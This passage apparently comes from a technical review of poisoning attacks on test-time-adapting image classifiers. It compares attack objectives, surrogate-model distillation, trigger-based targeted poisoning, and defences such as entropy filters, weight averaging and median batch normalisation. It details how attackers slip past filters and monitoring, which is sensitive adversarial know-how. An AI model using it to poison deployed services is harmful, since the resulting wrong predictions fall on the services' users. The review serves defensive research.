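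Some of the borrowed attacks even helped the model. On CIFAR-100-C, where TENT drifts badly without any attack, Adversarial Poisoning lowered its error from 60.25% to 33.87%. Averaging over several methods can hide effects like this, so results for individual methods are a better guide.

Concentrating the poison made TePA somewhat stronger, raising TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C to 40.31%, compared with 33.78% when the poison was spread evenly. Timing hardly mattered for the high-entropy attack, where concentrating the poison raised the average error by only half a point.

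### Two attacks built for the new rules

No single attack works well against every adaptation method, because the methods differ in which inputs they learn from. Su and colleagues therefore wrote two attack objectives, one for methods that learn from uncertain inputs and one for methods that discard them.

The high-entropy attack makes the model unsure about everything except that the true label is wrong. Let $\tilde x$ be a poisoned image with true label $y$, let $K$ be the number of classes, and let $p(k\mid\tilde x)$ be the probability that the surrogate gives to class $k$. The attacker minimises

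$$L_{\text{high}}(\tilde x)=-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log p(k\mid\tilde x)$$

With ten classes, the high-entropy attack's loss is lowest when the true class has probability zero and the other nine have 1/9 each. TePA maximises plain entropy, which leaves the true class at 1/10, like the rest. TENT then makes the prediction more confident by favouring one class. Under TePA that class may be the true one, in which case the poison trains the model towards the correct answer, a possibility the high-entropy attack removes.

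Su and colleagues also attribute the attack's strength to the large gradients that uncertain inputs produce. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient of the entropy is zero at an exact tie between the nine wrong classes. To produce a gradient, the poison has to fall slightly short of that tie, and it probably does after 40 rounds of search.

An operator can block such inputs by refusing to learn from uncertain predictions. The balanced low-entropy attack gets past that filter by making the model confidently wrong:

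$$L_{\text{low}}(\tilde x)=-\log p\big(m(y)\mid\tilde x\big)$$

Here $m(y)$ is the wrong class that the attacker assigns to true class $y$. The attacker keeps a running record of which classes the model confuses, and uses it to pair each true class with a different, plausible wrong class. If the model tends to mistake cats for dogs, the attacker alters cat images so that the model confidently classifies them as dogs, and pushes dog images towards some other class. Pushing every image towards its most likely wrong class would concentrate the poison in a few classes. EATA and ROID would then weaken the attack, because they give less weight to inputs from classes that have appeared too often.

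For both objectives, the attacker needs correct labels only for their own images. In both attacks, the attacker also trains the surrogate on the service's outputs and uses a penalty to keep the internal features of poisoned images close to those of ordinary ones.

On CIFAR-10-C, the results broadly match the design. The high-entropy attack raised TENT's error from 19.72% to 73.86%. EATA filters out uncertain inputs, and its error was much higher under the low-entropy attack (45.20%) than under the high-entropy one (29.73%). SAR has a similar filter, yet on CIFAR-100-C the high-entropy attack raised its error to 56.09%, compared with 43.25% for the low-entropy attack. A filter tuned on one benchmark may let more uncertain inputs through on another.

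The high-entropy attack raised CoTTA's error only slightly, from 16.46% to 17.54%. In all the CIFAR experiments, including those with concentrated poison, no attack raised the error of CoTTA or ROID by as much as five points. This is much better evidence of robustness than the failure of the older attacks, because it comes from attacks made for this setting. CoTTA was less robust on ImageNet-C, where concentrated MaxCE poison raised its error from 62.51% to 72.39%, more than either of the purpose-built attacks did. Since MaxCE is an off-the-shelf evasion attack, an attack designed specifically for CoTTA could probably do more damage still.

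The paper's abstract stresses the robustness found in these results, but its survey of related work cites the success of the new attacks as evidence of "significant adversarial risks". Both readings are fair, but they apply to different methods.

### Compared with not adapting at all

An operator who worries about poisoning can switch adaptation off, so the unadapted error rate is a useful baseline. The table gives the error rate (%) without an attack, then the highest rate under any evenly spread attack that Su and colleagues tried.

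| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.81 | 46.23 | 82.08 |
| TENT | 19.72 → 73.86 | 60.25 → 92.08 | 63.49 → 78.03 |
| RPL | 21.00 → 72.40 | 47.12 → 91.72 | – |
| EATA | 18.03 → 45.20 | 32.20 → 47.30 | – |
| TTAC | 17.41 → 34.00 | 31.93 → 40.73 | – |
| SAR | 18.94 → 26.80 | 31.62 → 56.09 | 61.26 → 72.58 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 → 18.34 | 32.13 → 32.81 | 63.02 → 68.83 |
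| ROID | 16.37 → 19.12 | 29.11 → 32.27 | 53.42 → 59.89 |

On ImageNet-C, even poisoned TENT made fewer errors than the unadapted model, so an operator who expected a constant attack would still have done better to adapt. On CIFAR-10-C, poisoned TENT had an error of 73.86%, compared with 43.81% for the unadapted model, so adapting would have been a bad choice. Poisoned EATA did slightly worse than the unadapted model on both CIFAR benchmarks. TTAC, CoTTA and ROID did better under attack than the unadapted model wherever Su and colleagues tested them.

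Most services would not be under constant attack. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT lowers error by 24.1 points when there is no attack and raises it by 30.1 points during the worst attack. If the model were reset after each attack, adapting would lower the average error as long as attacks covered less than about 44% of traffic for TENT, or about 95% for EATA.

These calculations favor adaptation because they use severity 5, where it helps most. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiments, TENT improved accuracy at severity 1 by only about four points, a gain that even a fairly weak attack could cancel. Averages are also more relevant to an operator than to a victim. An attacker chooses when to strike, and a patient or driver who gets a wrong answer during the attack isn't helped by the service's good record in other weeks.

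### Which safeguards did the work

To find out why CoTTA and ROID held up, Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C and added safeguards one at a time. The error rates under their two attacks, in per cent, were:

| | High-entropy attack | Balanced low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation alone | 73.86 | 54.07 |
| + entropy threshold | 35.86 | 46.24 |
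| + data augmentation | 20.05 | 24.01 |
| + weight averaging | 19.76 | 20.22 |
| + random restoration | 20.30 | 20.41 |

With the threshold, the model learns only from inputs with an entropy below $0.05\ln K$. For ten classes this is about 0.115, which requires at least 97.5% confidence in a single class. The threshold halved the error under the high-entropy attack but, as expected, helped much less against poisoned inputs that the model already classifies with high confidence.

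Data augmentation closed most of the remaining gap. It requires the model to give consistent answers to an image and altered copies of it. Su and colleagues suggest that the alterations move a poisoned image away from the precise pattern that makes it harmful. Adding weight averaging reduced the error under the high-entropy attack to 19.76%, almost the same as TENT's error without an attack.

Used alone, random restoration of weights to their source values limited the error to 50.68% under the high-entropy attack and 29.68% under the other, but it gave no further benefit when added to the full set of safeguards. Because the safeguards were added one after another, the table shows little about how weight averaging would perform without the first two.

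Augmentation, averaging and restoration do not obviously reduce accuracy. CoTTA uses all three and had a lower error than TENT on CIFAR-10-C before any attack. An operator still running plain TENT could remove most of the measured risk by changing methods.

The weak point is that the attacker never responded to the safeguards. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* tests some of the same defensive ideas against its own trigger-based attack. The entropy filters of EATA and SAR did not stop it, because the poisoned images had even lower entropy than benign ones. CoTTA's averaging held the success rate to about 13%, but the rate rose to about 41% when the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped the poisoned images, even without optimising the attack against averaging. Rifat and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*,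 are more pessimistic about defences in general and call existing ones "almost ineffective" against their attack, which needs no labelled images.

### How much of the weakness comes from the rebuilding

Su and colleagues had to modify DIA and TePA to fit their threat model, so the low scores are for the modified versions, not the original attacks. An attack that loses its main advantage will score low even against a vulnerable model.

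DIA changed the most. The rebuilt attacker computes the poison on the unadapted source model instead of the current one. The attacker can't use other people's images, so they split their own in two, turn one half into poison and aim it at the other half. Su and colleagues say in their appendix that this kind of objective wastes half of the attacker's queries. The search also runs for 40 rounds instead of the 500 Wu and colleagues used, and it limits pixel changes, which most of the original tests did not.

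The placement of the poison may matter more than any of these. The original DIA works mainly by distorting the mean and variance that a victim's image shares with the rest of its batch. Su and colleagues define a batch as a mixture of poisoned and benign inputs, but their appendix describes inserting the poison between benign batches. If poisoned and benign inputs were in separate batches, the rebuilt DIA could do harm only through lasting changes to the weights, which it was not designed to cause. The benchmark also omits the method that only refreshes batch statistics, against which DIA had its highest success rate on ImageNet-C.

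There is disagreement about what counts as the risk of adaptation. Su and colleagues hold that poison that spoils only one batch does not really attack the adaptation process, so counting it inflates the danger. But a user whose image was in that batch still gets a wrong answer. An operator who processes different customers' images together has to worry about both spoiled batches and attacks on the adaptation process.

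The changes to TePA weakened it in one way and strengthened it in another. The rebuilt version can no longer send its poison first, but it gets the target's actual source weights. For the original, Cong and colleagues had trained a separate network of a different design to stand in for the target, for example a VGG-11 in place of a ResNet-18.

Some of the paper's experiments help separate these explanations. Su and colleagues gave DIA the two aids their own attacks use, the updated surrogate and the feature penalty, and TENT's error rose only from 26.04% to 27.02%. For TePA, it rose from 33.78% to 38.79%. The missing aids therefore don't explain much of the weakness, although the split images and the separate batches still might.

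Without either aid, the high-entropy attack works from the frozen source model, as the rebuilt TePA does, and differs from it mainly in removing the true class from the target. It still raised TENT's error to 63.00%, nearly twice the error under TePA. A better objective therefore let an attacker do far more damage with no extra knowledge. This means that much of TENT's apparent robustness to the older attacks was due to weaknesses in those attacks.

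*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* later tested Su and colleagues' own attack in the same way. Applied unchanged to the trigger task, it succeeded 7.56% of the time against TENT on CIFAR-10-C. Refitting it to the new goal raised the success rate to 25.39%. In the same test, refitting raised the success rate of Rifat and colleagues' attack from 6.67% to 54.80%, and on ImageNet-C from zero to 92.08%. A borrowed attack can therefore score poorly simply because nobody has adjusted it properly.

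The claim of robustness is therefore strongest for CoTTA and ROID on the CIFAR benchmarks, where attacks designed for the restricted setting also failed. It is weakest for TENT and RPL, which the same attacks severely degraded.

### A precedent in federated learning

Researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier about federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the model to a small selection of devices. Each device trains it on its own data and returns the changes, which the server averages. An attacker who controls some of the devices can return harmful changes.

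In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues objected that studies of such attacks typically assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 a phone, buying them would cost over $6 billion. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Anyone with that much control over people's phones could make more money by stealing passwords.

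Drawing on surveys and discussions among experts, they proposed much lower limits. An attacker might corrupt the data on up to 0.1% of devices, or break into up to 0.01% and tamper with the updates directly. They then designed stronger attacks than the existing ones and tested them all within these limits. When the server simply averaged the updates, with no defence, corrupted data lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and direct tampering lowered it to 82.9%. On a set of shopping records, corrupted data lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3%, and direct tampering lowered it to 76.4%. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for a third dataset, of handwriting.) When the server scaled down any unusually large update, which takes little computation, the attacks lowered accuracy by no more than about one percentage point.

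The result with the precaution is impressive. The claim that plain averaging is "highly robust" is harder to accept, since tampering with one device in 10,000 lowered accuracy by nine points on the shopping data. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves argue elsewhere in the paper that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a commercial service.

They also studied only attacks that lower accuracy for everyone, not targeted attacks or backdoors, and assumed that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. Later work challenged that assumption. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) argues that an attacker need not break into any phones, because a laptop can imitate many of them with ordinary Android emulators. In *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr proposed an attacker between these two extremes, who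 compromises a few real devices and uses their data to train a generator of synthetic examples. Houmansadr had also worked on the 2021 paper. *BadSampler* (2024) presented an attack designed to work within all of the practical limits.

*FedPoisonTTP* later connected the two debates by applying both the restrictions and the high-entropy objective of Su and colleagues to federated models that adapt at test time. Its attacker sees only the shared model that the server sends out, takes part in only some rounds, and has to keep each update within a normal size. Even so, the paper reports substantial damage to the other participants.

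One part of the federated argument applies well to test-time adaptation. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an app insider who could reach a double-digit percentage of devices could probably control the server too, and so would not need poisoning. The insider in the DIA experiments may not need it either. That insider can read the current weights and every waiting image, and might find it easier to change the stored answers, unless the operator guards those more closely than the incoming images.

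The argument about cost applies less well to test-time adaptation. Controlling a large share of a billion phones is expensive, but supplying ten images in a batch of 200 may take only an account and a short script. The server in federated learning also picks a few devices at random from a huge pool, so most rounds include no attacker. A service that adapts to whatever arrives doesn't sample this way, so the attacker's share depends on how much other traffic there is and how strictly the operator limits each account.

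## The case that limited attackers are still dangerous

Su and colleagues measure the danger by the share of benign inputs that the model gets wrong. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Phuc Duc Nguyen and Quang Duc Nguyen argue that a rational attacker would care little about that share and would rather change a few chosen answers while leaving the rest alone. Their attacker is restricted in much the same way as Su and colleagues' attacker, yet it redirected between 79% and 96% of the chosen inputs on CIFAR-10-C.

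### Why an attacker would be selective

An attacker usually gains little from lowering a model's accuracy for everyone. Someone who wants a camera to misread one vehicle gains nothing if the service also starts confusing cats with dogs, and the extra mistakes give the operator a reason to investigate. A competitor or an extortionist, however, might want that general damage.

Making the model mislabel a whole class is more useful to an attacker, for example making a driving system read every "stop" sign as a "go" sign. But an operator can notice this without any labels by counting predictions. Suppose a service has ten equally common classes and answers 1,000 benign inputs, about 100 per class. If poison makes the model label every cat as a dog, the count for dogs doubles and the count for cats falls to zero. Poison aimed at one class also tends to make the model mislabel similar images the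 same way, which makes the spike larger.

Nguyen and Nguyen therefore tie the attack to a trigger, such as patches in the corners of an image or a faint wave across the whole image. Any image with the trigger should get the target label, whatever the image shows, while predictions for all other images should change little.

### What this attacker knows and can do

The attacker is an ordinary customer with a copy of the source model and some images of their own. They don't know the current weights, the adaptation method or its settings, and they can't see anyone else's inputs. These rules are stricter than those of Su and colleagues in two respects. The attacker crafts every input on the unchanged source model, instead of keeping a surrogate model up to date by watching the service's answers. Perturbations are also limited to 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range, compared with 30% in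 Su and colleagues' work. But the attacker may send any number of inputs, and in the main experiments supplies half of each batch of 200.

The attacker also has to get the trigger into the victim's image, perhaps by putting a sticker on an object that the victim's camera will photograph or by adding a pattern to the file before it reaches the service. This is a considerable power, even though the attacker never needs to see the resulting image. An attacker who has it could instead try ordinary evasion, using a patch designed to fool the source model without any poisoning. Nguyen and Nguyen compare their method only with other poisoning attacks, so it isn't clear how much the poison adds to what a well-designed patch could do.

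Poisoning does give the attacker more freedom in choosing the pattern. On CIFAR-10-C, fewer than 4% of triggered images got the target label when there was no poison, so the triggers did almost nothing by themselves. The attack also worked with WaNet, a trigger that warps the image too slightly for people to notice, with success rates from 81% to almost 100% depending on the adaptation method.

### Practising on simulated batches

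The attacker can't see the batch that the poison will join, so they practise on batches of their own images. In each batch, some images carry the trigger and stand in for the victims, some carry the alterations that the attacker is developing, and the rest stay clean and stand in for other users' images. The roles and proportions change at random from one batch to the next. Poison that works across many such mixtures is more likely to work in a real batch. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning.

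The simulation runs the source model with fresh batch statistics and leaves out the operator's weight update. The attack therefore optimizes the poison to affect its victims through the shared mean and variance, as in the simplified version of DIA.

The attacker tries to make the stand-in victims receive the target label while keeping the predictions for the clean images the same as in an untouched batch. These goals conflict because both depend on the same statistics, so a shift that changes the predictions for the triggered images tends to change those for the clean ones too. Nguyen and Nguyen compared the change to the poison that would serve each goal and found that the two changes at least partly opposed each other in 99.9% of steps.

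An attacker who simply adds the goals of success and stealth together gets a stealthy attack that usually fails. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, the average success rate over several adaptation methods was 87.43% when the attacker pursued only success and 37.65% when the attacker pursued both. Nguyen and Nguyen instead rank the goals, reasoning that a failed attack is worthless however stealthy it is. Their method keeps each adjustment close to the one that would most improve success and lets stealth influence it only within that limit. This raised the average to 91.03%, slightly higher than pursuing success alone.

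### How often the attack succeeds

The main experiments cover five adaptation methods: TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO (a newer method that also relies on entropy). Each range below gives the lowest and highest attack success rates, in per cent, across these five methods and two triggers.

| | No attack | Su and colleagues, adapted | Rifat and colleagues, adapted | Nguyen and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
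| CIFAR-10-C | 2.8–3.6 | 22.8–60.6 | 50.2–63.3 | 79.3–95.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.1–1.0 | 30.2–77.8 | 43.7–80.8 | 66.9–93.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 0–0.1 | 21.0–54.1 | 72.0–96.0 | 88.5–97.0 |

The two older attacks were not designed for triggers, so Nguyen and Nguyen added those attacks' objectives to the simulated-batch training. The new attack still does much better than both on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C with the wave trigger, Rifat and colleagues' adapted attack comes within five points of the new attack against TENT and within about one point against SAR.

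Most of the success seems to come from simulating batches and pursuing a simple objective, pushing triggered images towards the target label. That combination alone achieves the 87.43% above, and ranking the goals adds less than four points, so an attacker could be dangerous without the more sophisticated mathematics.

As with DIA, the attack works better when images are more heavily corrupted. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, the patch trigger succeeded 72.12% of the time at severity 1 and 85.95% at severity 5. Brightness was consistently among the hardest of the 15 corruptions for the attacker.

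The choice of network made a bigger difference. The CIFAR results in the table come from the small ResNet-32. With the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, success ranged from 37% to 76%. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that the attack transfers better to smaller networks, but size can't fully explain the difference, since the very high ImageNet-C figures also come from ResNet-50.

### How quiet the attack is

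An operator without labels can still watch for odd behaviour, and Nguyen and Nguyen use two measures of it. Both compare the attacked model with the same model adapting normally, using only inputs without the trigger.

Entropy distribution drift (EDD) measures how much the attack changes the model's confidence. It is the smallest average shift that would turn the entropies of the normal predictions into the entropies under attack. If every prediction's entropy rose by 0.2, the drift would be 0.2. Augmentation disagreement inconsistency (ADI) measures how much the attack changes the model's stability. The operator checks how often the model gives different answers for an image and an altered copy of it, and the score is the change in that rate caused by the attack. On both measures, a lower score means the attack is less noticeable.

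| EDD / ADI | Su and colleagues, adapted | Rifat and colleagues, adapted | Nguyen and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.16 / 18.08 | 0.60 / 28.06 | 0.23 / 21.14 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.10 / 14.39 | 0.62 / 19.09 | 0.16 / 15.36 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.15 / 17.95 | 0.60 / 31.07 | 0.24 / 22.29 |

The adapted attack of Su and colleagues is the stealthiest on every benchmark but succeeds least often in nearly every test. The new attack is only slightly less stealthy and much more effective. It also beats the adapted attack of Rifat and colleagues on both success and stealth. On CIFAR-10-C, the new attack kept the distribution of predicted labels close to normal, with a KL divergence of 0.006 (zero would mean identical distributions). The adapted attack of Rifat and colleagues had a divergence above 0.03 and produced visible spikes.

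These results show that the attack is less noticeable than some others, but not that an operator would miss it. Nguyen and Nguyen set no alarm threshold, and some of the scores look large. With ten classes, entropy in natural logarithms can't exceed 2.30, so a drift of 0.23 is a tenth of the whole range. If the disagreement score is in percentage points, as its size suggests, anyone who ran that check would find a change of 21 hard to overlook. But an operator has no attack-free copy of the stream to compare with, and changes in the weather, such as fog, also affect confidence and stability, so the operator might mistake a moderate drift for an effect of the weather.

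The stealth objective also has little effect on the scores from the two measures designed to detect the attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the scores were 0.245 and 20.12 when the attacker ignored stealth, and 0.225 and 20.19 with the full method. The benefit appears in the label counts, which had clear spikes when the attacker ignored stealth but not with the full method.

More seriously, a real operator can't restrict the check to inputs without the trigger. The operator sees all 200 predictions in the batch, including those for the redirected victims and the attacker's 100 images. If 5% of the inputs to a 1,000-class service carried the trigger, and nearly all of them got the same label, that label would appear about fifty times as often as usual. An attacker with few victims could avoid such a spike. But success tends to fall when fewer images in the batch carry the trigger, so the published rates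 may be too high for an attack on a single person.

### Filtering out uncertain inputs

The entropy filters in EATA and SAR miss Nguyen and Nguyen's poisoned samples because the model's predictions are even more confident on them than on benign images. SAR was the easiest of the five methods to attack on both CIFAR benchmarks. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack success rate against SAR was 95.90% with the wave trigger and 93.33% with the patch.

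Two other groups found the same weakness with different attacks. Park, Hwang and colleagues, who proposed *MedBN*, poisoned 20% of each batch with a version of DIA and then applied the filters of two adaptation methods. At least 15% of the inputs that passed were still poisoned. Rifat and colleagues found that most of their poisoned inputs had low entropy. An operator can hardly discard the inputs the model is confident about instead, because the model learns most reliably from them.

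SAR's other safeguard limits the harm from large, noisy updates, but there were few of these in Park and colleagues' experiments because the poison mostly produced small gradients.

### Averaging over time

CoTTA resisted the attack much better, limiting its success rate to about 13%. When Nguyen and Nguyen altered the poisoned images, the rate rose to about 41% with either trigger. They argue that the altered images push the weights in a consistent direction, so their effect builds up in the average of the weights, while the effects of more fragile poison cancel out.

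CoTTA's use of altered copies of its inputs is another explanation, and it fits the attack's design better, because the poison learns to work through the batch statistics, which weight averaging does not protect. In Su and colleagues' defence tests, adding this kind of augmentation reduced errors far more than adding averaging afterwards. Poison that depends on an exact pattern of pixels might fail once CoTTA alters the image, though it might survive if it had already been through similar alterations. Testing CoTTA's safeguards one at a time against the trigger attack would show which explanation is right.

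The recovery to 41% shows that CoTTA's first result was too optimistic. The 41% figure is also a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because nobody optimised the poison against CoTTA. Even so, 41% is much better for an operator than 90%, and CoTTA remains the strongest defence that Nguyen and Nguyen tested.

They do not report a test of averaging the statistics instead of the weights. Park and colleagues found that a running average of the mean and variance, starting from the stored source values, reduced DIA's success rate on ImageNet-C from 97.78% to 11.02%. On CIFAR-10-C the rate fell from 83.91% to 18.18%, and it was only 16.13% even when the attacker poisoned every batch. The operator has to choose how slowly the average moves, because a slow average resists poison but takes longer to adjust to new conditions. This defence protects the statistics that the trigger attack manipulates,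 so it is an obvious candidate for the next test.

### Replacing the mean with a median

*MedBN* subtracts the median of each channel's activations instead of their mean. If the attacker supplies fewer than half of the values, the median stays between the smallest and largest benign values.

The guarantee covers only the centre of the distribution. *MedBN* still measures spread by averaging squared distances from the median, and a few extreme inputs can inflate that average. In the earlier example of a batch of 200 with 40 poisoned activations of 10, ordinary batch normalisation turned a benign activation of 1 into about −0.24. If the benign values follow a bell curve, *MedBN* would turn it into about 0.15, preserving its sign but removing most of its magnitude. Park and colleagues also tried using a median to measure spread, which defended well but substantially reduced accuracy.

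In its developers' own tests, the simpler version of the defence greatly reduced the success of DIA, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the batch and the defence. With 40 poisoned inputs out of 200 on CIFAR-10-C, the attack's success rate against TENT fell from 72.36% to 18.36%. With 20 on ImageNet-C, it fell from 91.47% to 0.44%. For the method that only refreshes batch statistics, the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point on the CIFAR benchmarks and about three on ImageNet-C.

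Protection weakens as the attacker sends more poison. The following attack success rates, in per cent, are for the method that only refreshes batch statistics, on CIFAR-10-C:

| Poisoned inputs out of 200 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.60 | 42.00 | 84.00 | 96.67 | 99.47 |
| Median | 7.07 | 10.27 | 19.20 | 26.80 | 38.27 |

The median did far worse against the trigger attack. Nguyen and Nguyen still succeeded between 71.85% and 84.44% of the time, only 5 to 16 points less than without the defence. They attribute the earlier good results to gradient masking, which makes an attack harder to find without making the model much safer. An attacker searching for poison needs to know how a small change to each pixel would affect the outcome. The median equals one particular value in the batch, so a tiny change to any other value doesn't move it. The attacker therefore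 gets almost no guidance on how to move the median, even though shifting many values together would work.

An attacker can get around this by crafting the poison on a copy of the model that uses ordinary batch normalisation, where the search runs smoothly, and then sending the poison to the protected model. A grey-box attacker with the public checkpoint would probably do this anyway. Rifat and colleagues made the same argument a year earlier.

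The trick works because poison can consist of many small shifts instead of a few extreme values. Suppose a channel's activations follow a bell curve and 20% of them move up by one standard deviation. The mean rises by 0.20 standard deviations and the median by about 0.18. A median protects well against a few wild outliers but hardly at all against many small shifts in the same direction, which a tight perturbation bound is more likely to produce.

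Gradient masking may not explain the whole gap. In Nguyen and Nguyen's default setting, the attacker supplies exactly half of the batch, and the median's guarantee no longer applies at that share. Park and colleagues mostly tested shares of 10% and 20%. The best evidence that the median also fails at lower shares comes from Rifat and colleagues, who found it largely ineffective on CIFAR-10-C when 20% of the batch was poisoned. But they were trying to cause general errors, and in their main experiments the attacker had the current weights and used the other inputs in the batch. Testing the trigger attack against *MedBN* at a 20% share would separate the effect of gradient masking from that of the attacker's larger share.

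Park and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to their defence, *MedBN*, by keeping the median of the poisoned inputs close to that of the benign ones. This attack succeeded 7.47% of the time against *MedBN*. It also did much worse than plain DIA against an unprotected model (31.87% compared with 72.36%), so the added requirement had weakened the attack itself, and the low success rate against *MedBN* is weak evidence that the defence works.

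Nguyen and Nguyen also tested a defence from work on backdoors that tries to remove the trigger from incoming images. It lowered the patch trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10-C to between 51% and 66%, a bigger reduction than the median achieved. They report no result for this defence against the wave or the warped image, which have no separate patch to remove.

### What the attacker still needs

The attack works only if the poison and the victim's image are in the same batch. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that an attacker can improve the odds by flooding the service with inputs. To fill half of every batch, the attacker has to keep sending as many images as all other customers combined until a triggered image arrives. An attacker who can time the victim's image, for instance by driving a marked car past a camera, would need only a short burst. The attack gets weaker as the attacker's share of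 the batch falls, which Nguyen and Nguyen list as one of its two main limitations.

The other is the narrow range of monitoring tested. Nguyen and Nguyen say they did not try detectors that track drift over time or detectors that look for unusual internal features. Counting inputs per account is simpler and might be a bigger obstacle. A customer who suddenly accounts for half of all traffic will stand out in that count, however natural the predictions look, so the attacker would have to spread the poison over many accounts.

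All five methods in the main experiments adapt batch normalisation layers, and the attack depends on the statistics those layers compute across each batch. An operator could keep the poison away from the victim by batching each customer's images separately, but a customer who sends only a few images at a time would then get unreliable statistics and lose much of the benefit of adaptation.

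## Does the attacker need the model's current weights?

An attacker usually doesn't need the current weights if they have the source model and can see the full answers the service returns. Su and colleagues compared attackers who differed only in which copy of the model they used, and found that those with a well-maintained surrogate did nearly as much damage as those with the current weights. Attackers without the source model are weaker but can still seriously harm some adaptation methods. The term "grey-box" hides these differences because researchers use it for attackers who know quite different things.

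### What each attacker knows

In the attack by Cong and colleagues, the attacker never sees the target's weights, before or after adaptation, which would normally make the attack black-box. However, Su and colleagues call it grey-box, and Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) call it white-box in *R.I.P*. Su and colleagues also contradict themselves in their appendix, saying in one passage that the attacker has the source model and in another, correctly, that the attacker trains a separate network.

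The label "white-box" can also cover several kinds of access. In *FedPoisonTTP*, the white-box attacker has the current weights, the gradients and other users' inputs, and the grey-box attacker has none of them, so comparing the two can't show how much the weights alone matter.

The table shows what each study gives its attacker. Nguyen and Nguyen's trigger attack comes from *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*.

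| | Architecture | Source weights | Current weights | Service's answers | Training data | Adaptation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Not needed in most tests |
| Su and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Full probabilities | No | Not needed, but useful |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Yes | Yes | No | None | No | No |
| Cong and colleagues | No | No | No | None | Similar data | Yes |
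| Hoang and colleagues | No | No | No | Label only | No | No |

Nguyen and Nguyen assume an attacker who is grey-box in the usual sense. Su and colleagues do too, but their attacker also learns from the service's answers.

Su and colleagues' attacker can use knowledge of the adaptation method to choose between the high-entropy and low-entropy attacks. Without it, the attacker would have to guess or try both. Cong and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the method. They argue that adaptation methods should be public so that experts can check their security, as with ciphers, and that operators may settle on a few good ones. If they do, the attacker will have few likely methods to consider, but a company can still keep its choice private.

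### Keeping a copy of a changing model

The attacker of Su and colleagues starts with the source model as a surrogate and crafts the first poisoned batch on it. The service classifies those images and returns the current model's probabilities for every class. The attacker then trains the surrogate to give the same probabilities for the same images, a technique called distillation, by minimising

$$L_{\text{dist}}=\frac{1}{|B_a|}\sum_{x\in B_a}\frac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\hat\theta_t)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x;\hat\theta_t)\,\|\,h(x;\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

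Here $B_a$ is the attacker's batch, $\theta_t$ stands for the current weights and $\hat\theta_t$ for the surrogate's, and $h(x;\theta)$ is the list of class probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to image $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the lists are identical. Its value depends on which list comes first, so the loss averages the two directions.

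Suppose the current model gives an image a 90% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a cat, while the surrogate gives 60% and 40%. The two divergences are 0.23 and 0.31, so this image adds about 0.27 to the average. Training lowers that figure by making the surrogate more confident that the image shows a dog.

If the service returned only the word "dog", the attacker would see no disagreement, because the surrogate's top choice is also "dog". The loss above needs full probabilities. An attacker could instead train the surrogate on labels alone, but would learn much less from each answer. Su and colleagues tested only the version with probabilities.

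The attacker trains the surrogate for ten steps after each poisoned batch. This requires no extra queries, because the attacker learns from the target's answers to the poisoned inputs they were already sending. The surrogate is always slightly out of date, since other people's inputs keep changing the target until the next poisoned batch arrives.

The exact form of the loss matters little. When Su and colleagues used only the first of the two divergences, TENT's error under the high-entropy attack rose from 73.86% to 74.35%, and EATA's error under the low-entropy attack fell from 45.20% to 43.99%.

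### Source model, surrogate and current weights compared

To measure what the weights are worth, Su and colleagues crafted the same attacks on three different models: the source model, the surrogate and the current model itself. None of these attackers could read other users' inputs. The targets were TENT, EATA and SAR on CIFAR-10-C, with the attacker supplying half of the inputs. The attacks used feature matching, the penalty that keeps the internal features of poisoned images close to those of ordinary ones. The average error rates on benign inputs, in per cent, were:

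| Model used to craft the poison | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 27.74 | 26.38 |
| Surrogate | 42.02 | 42.72 |
| Current model | 45.48 | 42.46 |

Without an attack, these methods average 18.90% error. Under the low-entropy attack, using the surrogate caused 87% as much extra error as using the current weights. Under the high-entropy attack, the surrogate caused a quarter of a percentage point more error than the current weights, but the difference is probably noise. Hiding the current weights gives an operator little protection if attackers can get the source model and the full outputs.

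The table understates what an attacker with only the source model can do, because feature matching weakened the high-entropy attack in that setting. Removing feature matching raised the average error from 26.38% to 35.43%. A sensible attacker would use whichever version works best on each target, so the next table gives the highest error rate (%) from any combination of the two attacks, with or without feature matching.

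| | No attack | Source model | Surrogate | Current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72 | 63.00 | 73.86 | 73.62 |
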